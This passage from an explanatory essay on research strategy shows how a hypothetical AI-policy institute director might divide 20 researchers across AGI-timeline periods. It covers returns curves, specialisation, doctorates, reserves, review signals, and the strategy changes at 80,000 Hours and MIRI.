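(The third row adds up to 21 because of rounding.) Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so the best split puts more people on whichever period has the most weight. The number of people on the nearest period ranges from 2 to 13, and nobody has measured which curve fits an institute of this kind.

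She can limit the damage by choosing something in between. With the milder leverage multipliers, the weights are about 24, 27, 21 and 28%, and logarithmic returns give 5, 5, 4 and 6 people. Square-root returns change each number by at most about one person, because the weights are nearly equal.

With logarithmic returns, she can also measure the harm from a wrong division as a loss of staff. If the first set of weights is right but she divides people by the adjusted set, her 20 researchers do as much good as 15 who are correctly divided. The loss is the same if the adjusted set is right and she uses the first. If she compromises by using the milder weights, her 20 researchers do as much good as about 19 if the first set is right, and 18 if the adjusted set is right. Unless she has strong evidence for one set, the compromise is clearly the better choice.

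### What the calculation leaves out

The formula ignores other organisations' work on the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have 100 people on the period before 2029, 50 on 2029–32, 30 on 2033–36 and 20 on later years. If all 220 people, including the director's staff of 20, should be divided according to the first set of weights, she should put her entire staff on the years after 2036. Even under the weights that favour early work, she should put nobody on the period before 2029, one person on 2029–32, 11 on 2033–36 and eight on later years.

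Knowing which periods others are preparing for could therefore matter more than refining the weights. Nobody has good figures on this, but she could ask ten similar institutes. People at different institutes aren't interchangeable, though. If her policy writers know the regulators who will decide something in 2028, a hundred people elsewhere who don't know them are a poor substitute.

The formula also assumes that each person's work helps in only one period. A paper on inspecting AI companies might help a regulator in 2028 and another in 2031, and should get credit for both. Records of how offices work are useful in any later year. It is often easier to estimate what each project would contribute to each period, multiply by the weights and add up the results than to assign people to periods directly.

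Teams need a whole number of people and often have a minimum size. One person can't run a scenario exercise, observe it and play the minister in it. If the formula assigns 1.6 people to a period and the work needs three, the director should either assign three people or leave that work to another institute.

### Specialising within a shared portfolio

Leaving work to others fits Ord's advice that somebody should prepare for each plausible period while individuals specialise. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, choosing one period is a mistake only when people treat it as certain and everybody else chooses it too.

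The same reasoning applies to institutes. Suppose four institutes each have 20 researchers, and each needs two of them per period just to keep up with the relevant companies, laws and officials. If every institute covers all four periods, each has 12 people left for research, or 48 in total, compared with 72 in total if each covers only one period.

Specialising is emotionally harder than it looks on paper because people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Ord replies that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was bad. If the field prepares for four periods and AI arrives in one of them, some of the work aimed at the other three will look wasted even if the field divided its work well.

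Specialists can also harm one another. An institute that prepares for 2028 might raise money by warning of imminent disaster, and leave an institute that prepares for 2038 with nobody willing to listen. Ord therefore advises people to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late, and to be less willing to compromise their values for the current leaders of companies and governments.

A shared portfolio works only if institutes tell one another what they are doing. The example institute could publish one page each January showing how many people work on each subject and which period they are preparing for. This would take almost no work, and a director elsewhere who saw that nobody was preparing for 2033–36 could assign people to it.

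### Doctorates, long contracts and reserves

Ord lists doctorates among the projects that can do a lot of good but take years to produce results. The director earlier assumed that her six students would do nothing useful before they finished in late 2032. If they instead spend 30% of their time on work the institute can use, the degree has to make them 1.5 times as effective to be justified under Greenblatt's weights, down from 1.7 times. With Levin's adjustment, it has to make them 2.5 times as effective, down from 3.1 times.

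She can ask each student what the degree would let them do that they can't do now. Suppose two are learning to test AI systems, which nobody else at the institute can do, and four are improving skills they mostly have already. She could keep the two in training and offer research posts to the other four, ideally with leave from their universities so they can go back. Accepting should be voluntary, because a student who gives up a doctorate because of a forecast suffers most of the harm if the forecast is wrong.

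An institute can offer long contracts even if it expects short timelines, because a contract commits it to a person, who can change subjects. Somebody on a one-year contract might lose a quarter of her time to a three-month search for the next job. The same search would take up 5% of a five-year contract. The director can therefore offer five-year posts and review the projects every year, as long as she hires people who can work in at least two of the institute's areas and has enough money to pay them properly if she has to end a contract early.

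Reserves protect the team if a grant is late or a funder withdraws, and could also pay for extra work if it became obvious that AGI was months away. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, a funder that recognised this moment and could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months had a 36% better chance of success. But they expected new money to be a poor substitute for existing knowledge by then, and assumed that doubling research spending in those months would make research only about 3.5% more productive. So a reserve is mainly useful to an institute that already has people who know what to do and a written plan for what they would drop.

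One year's spending seems a reasonable reserve for the example institute. If it held enough for four years, it might still have unspent money when transformative AI arrived, since on the averaged forecast there is about a 28% chance of that happening before the end of 2030. The institute should also check who controls the reserve, because the money can't keep a team together if the host won't let it hire. According to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring from 2020. The faculty later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that the reasons for the freeze are not public.

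After these decisions, the staff might look like this:

| Work in 2027 (illustrative) | People | Periods it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies that automate AI research | 6 | Before 2029, 2029–32 |
| Checks on power when AI does officials' work | 5 | 2029–32, 2033–36 |
| Records of how offices work before AI changes them | 5 | 2033–36, after 2036 |
| Doctoral training | 2 | 2033–36, after 2036 |
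| Testing AI tools and checking their work | 2 | All four |

If we divide each team evenly among the periods it serves, the four periods get about 3.5, 6, 6.5 and 4 people. Under the milder weights, this is worth about one researcher less than the ideal division, a small loss in exchange for keeping teams whole.

### Institutes that changed course

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made one of the clearest public shifts towards AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives three main reasons: AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the organisation's staff had expected five years earlier, people still had a chance to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms, and the organisation could help more people take that chance. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the shift changed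 how it used its staff more than what it believed.

It decided what to cut by asking which projects competed for the same people's time. It planned to keep listing jobs outside AI, though with a higher bar, because this took little time away from finding AI jobs. It mostly stopped writing new articles on other subjects, because its writers couldn't do that and also cover AI properly. It still went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly finished and had a publisher. A director who has to drop a subject could sort her own projects this way.

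80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would do little or no research on careers outside AI and less to build the wider effective altruism community, and it described the change as a bet that might fail. One reader replied that a trusted adviser with thirteen years of experience would be hard to replace, and wanted the AI work to have a separate name and organisation. Staff answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website, but that this wouldn't settle what to do with the people it already had. They added that they had announced the change partly so that others could adjust their plans.

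80,000 Hours originally wrote in the announcement that AGI by 2030 was plausible. After January 2026, it changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the strategy, which was sensible if the argument for working on AI was nearly as strong with AGI arriving in 2033 as in 2029.

MIRI announced a bigger change in 2024, when it gave policy and communications priority over the technical alignment research it had begun with. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that the new objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes nothing less will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to stop doing work that can't lead to a shutdown, however good the work is.

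The change took time away from MIRI's other work. A member of its communications team wrote that the shift was much of the reason 2024 looked quieter from outside. MIRI was also doing much less alignment research, and its legal status as a charity limited its work in Washington. A reader of its published strategy (MIRI, 2024) wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills. MIRI had some financial room to adapt, with two years of reserves according to an automatically generated summary of its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024).

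The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. Its closing statement gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that long-term academic research had become pointless. The statement does show what can outlast an institute: its papers, research agendas for others to continue, and the people its economics training programme had sent to universities including Stanford, MIT and Zurich. The example institute could prepare for its own closure by keeping its interview records in an archive that another organisation has agreed to take over.

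### Reviews on fixed dates

The director can review the whole plan each January and do a shorter check each July. Between reviews, she changes it only if one of a few signals appears. In 2025, 80,000 Hours similarly said it would identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. A reader called untanglerfish asked it to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

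A public commitment of this kind makes it harder to explain away bad news. But the signals should be relevant to the decision. Investment might fall because of a recession while AI research continued to speed up, and a model might pass a benchmark without being able to do any of the institute's important work. Each signal needs a threshold that an outsider could check and a stated change to the plan if that threshold is reached.

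| Signal (all thresholds illustrative) | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| An outside inspector confirms that AI systems do most of a leading company's research | Move three people from office records to rules for companies, and publish useful drafts within a month |
| No company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | Give the fast forecast less weight and consider one new long study |
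| Reviewers prefer AI drafts to the institute's own in three of four blind tests | Move two writers from drafting to checking, and postpone more questions |
| Governments open formal talks on pausing AI development | Move two policy writers to the question of who could order a halt |
| The reserve falls below six months' spending | Sign no new long contracts |

She should also work out in advance how far each signal would change her mind. She currently gives the fast, middle and slow forecasts a third of the weight each. Their probabilities that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027 are 60%, 95% and 99%. If it hasn't, each forecast's new weight is its percentage divided by the sum of the three (254), which gives 24%, 37% and 39%, so the fast forecast keeps most of its weight. If the Superhuman AI Researcher that the fast forecast predicts for 2027 hasn't arrived either,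 she should cut that forecast's weight further.

At each review, someone other than the director should present the case for changing the plan. The review should end with a dated page that records the forecast, the staff numbers and the reasons, so that the next review can start from what people believed at the time.

A research director can fail by reacting to every news item. In 2025 prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier several times, so a director who reorganised after each change would have had little time for research. Ord recommends spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead, because much of it will be irrelevant if transformative AI arrives in 2035.

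She should leave the plan alone until the staff calculation shows at least two or three people in the wrong place. Suppose the right division is 3, 5, 4 and 8 people, and she has 4, 5, 4 and 7. With logarithmic returns, she loses about a fifth of a researcher's output each year. If a person loses three months of work by changing subjects, correcting the mistake would take over a year to make up for that loss. If three people are in the wrong place, she loses about 1.6 researchers' output each year, and moving all three makes up for the lost work within six months.

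The opposite mistake is never revising the plan. A funder who adopted a spending rate from Cook and Corlouer's article in October 2022 and never looked at it again would still be relying on a fortune that disappeared a month later. Institutes make the same mistake when they renew a project because its staff are good and its funder is happy. To avoid this, the director can ask a colleague each January to write a page on what the institute would do with 20 researchers if it were starting that day. If an existing project isn't on the page, its team should have to explain why it deserves another year.
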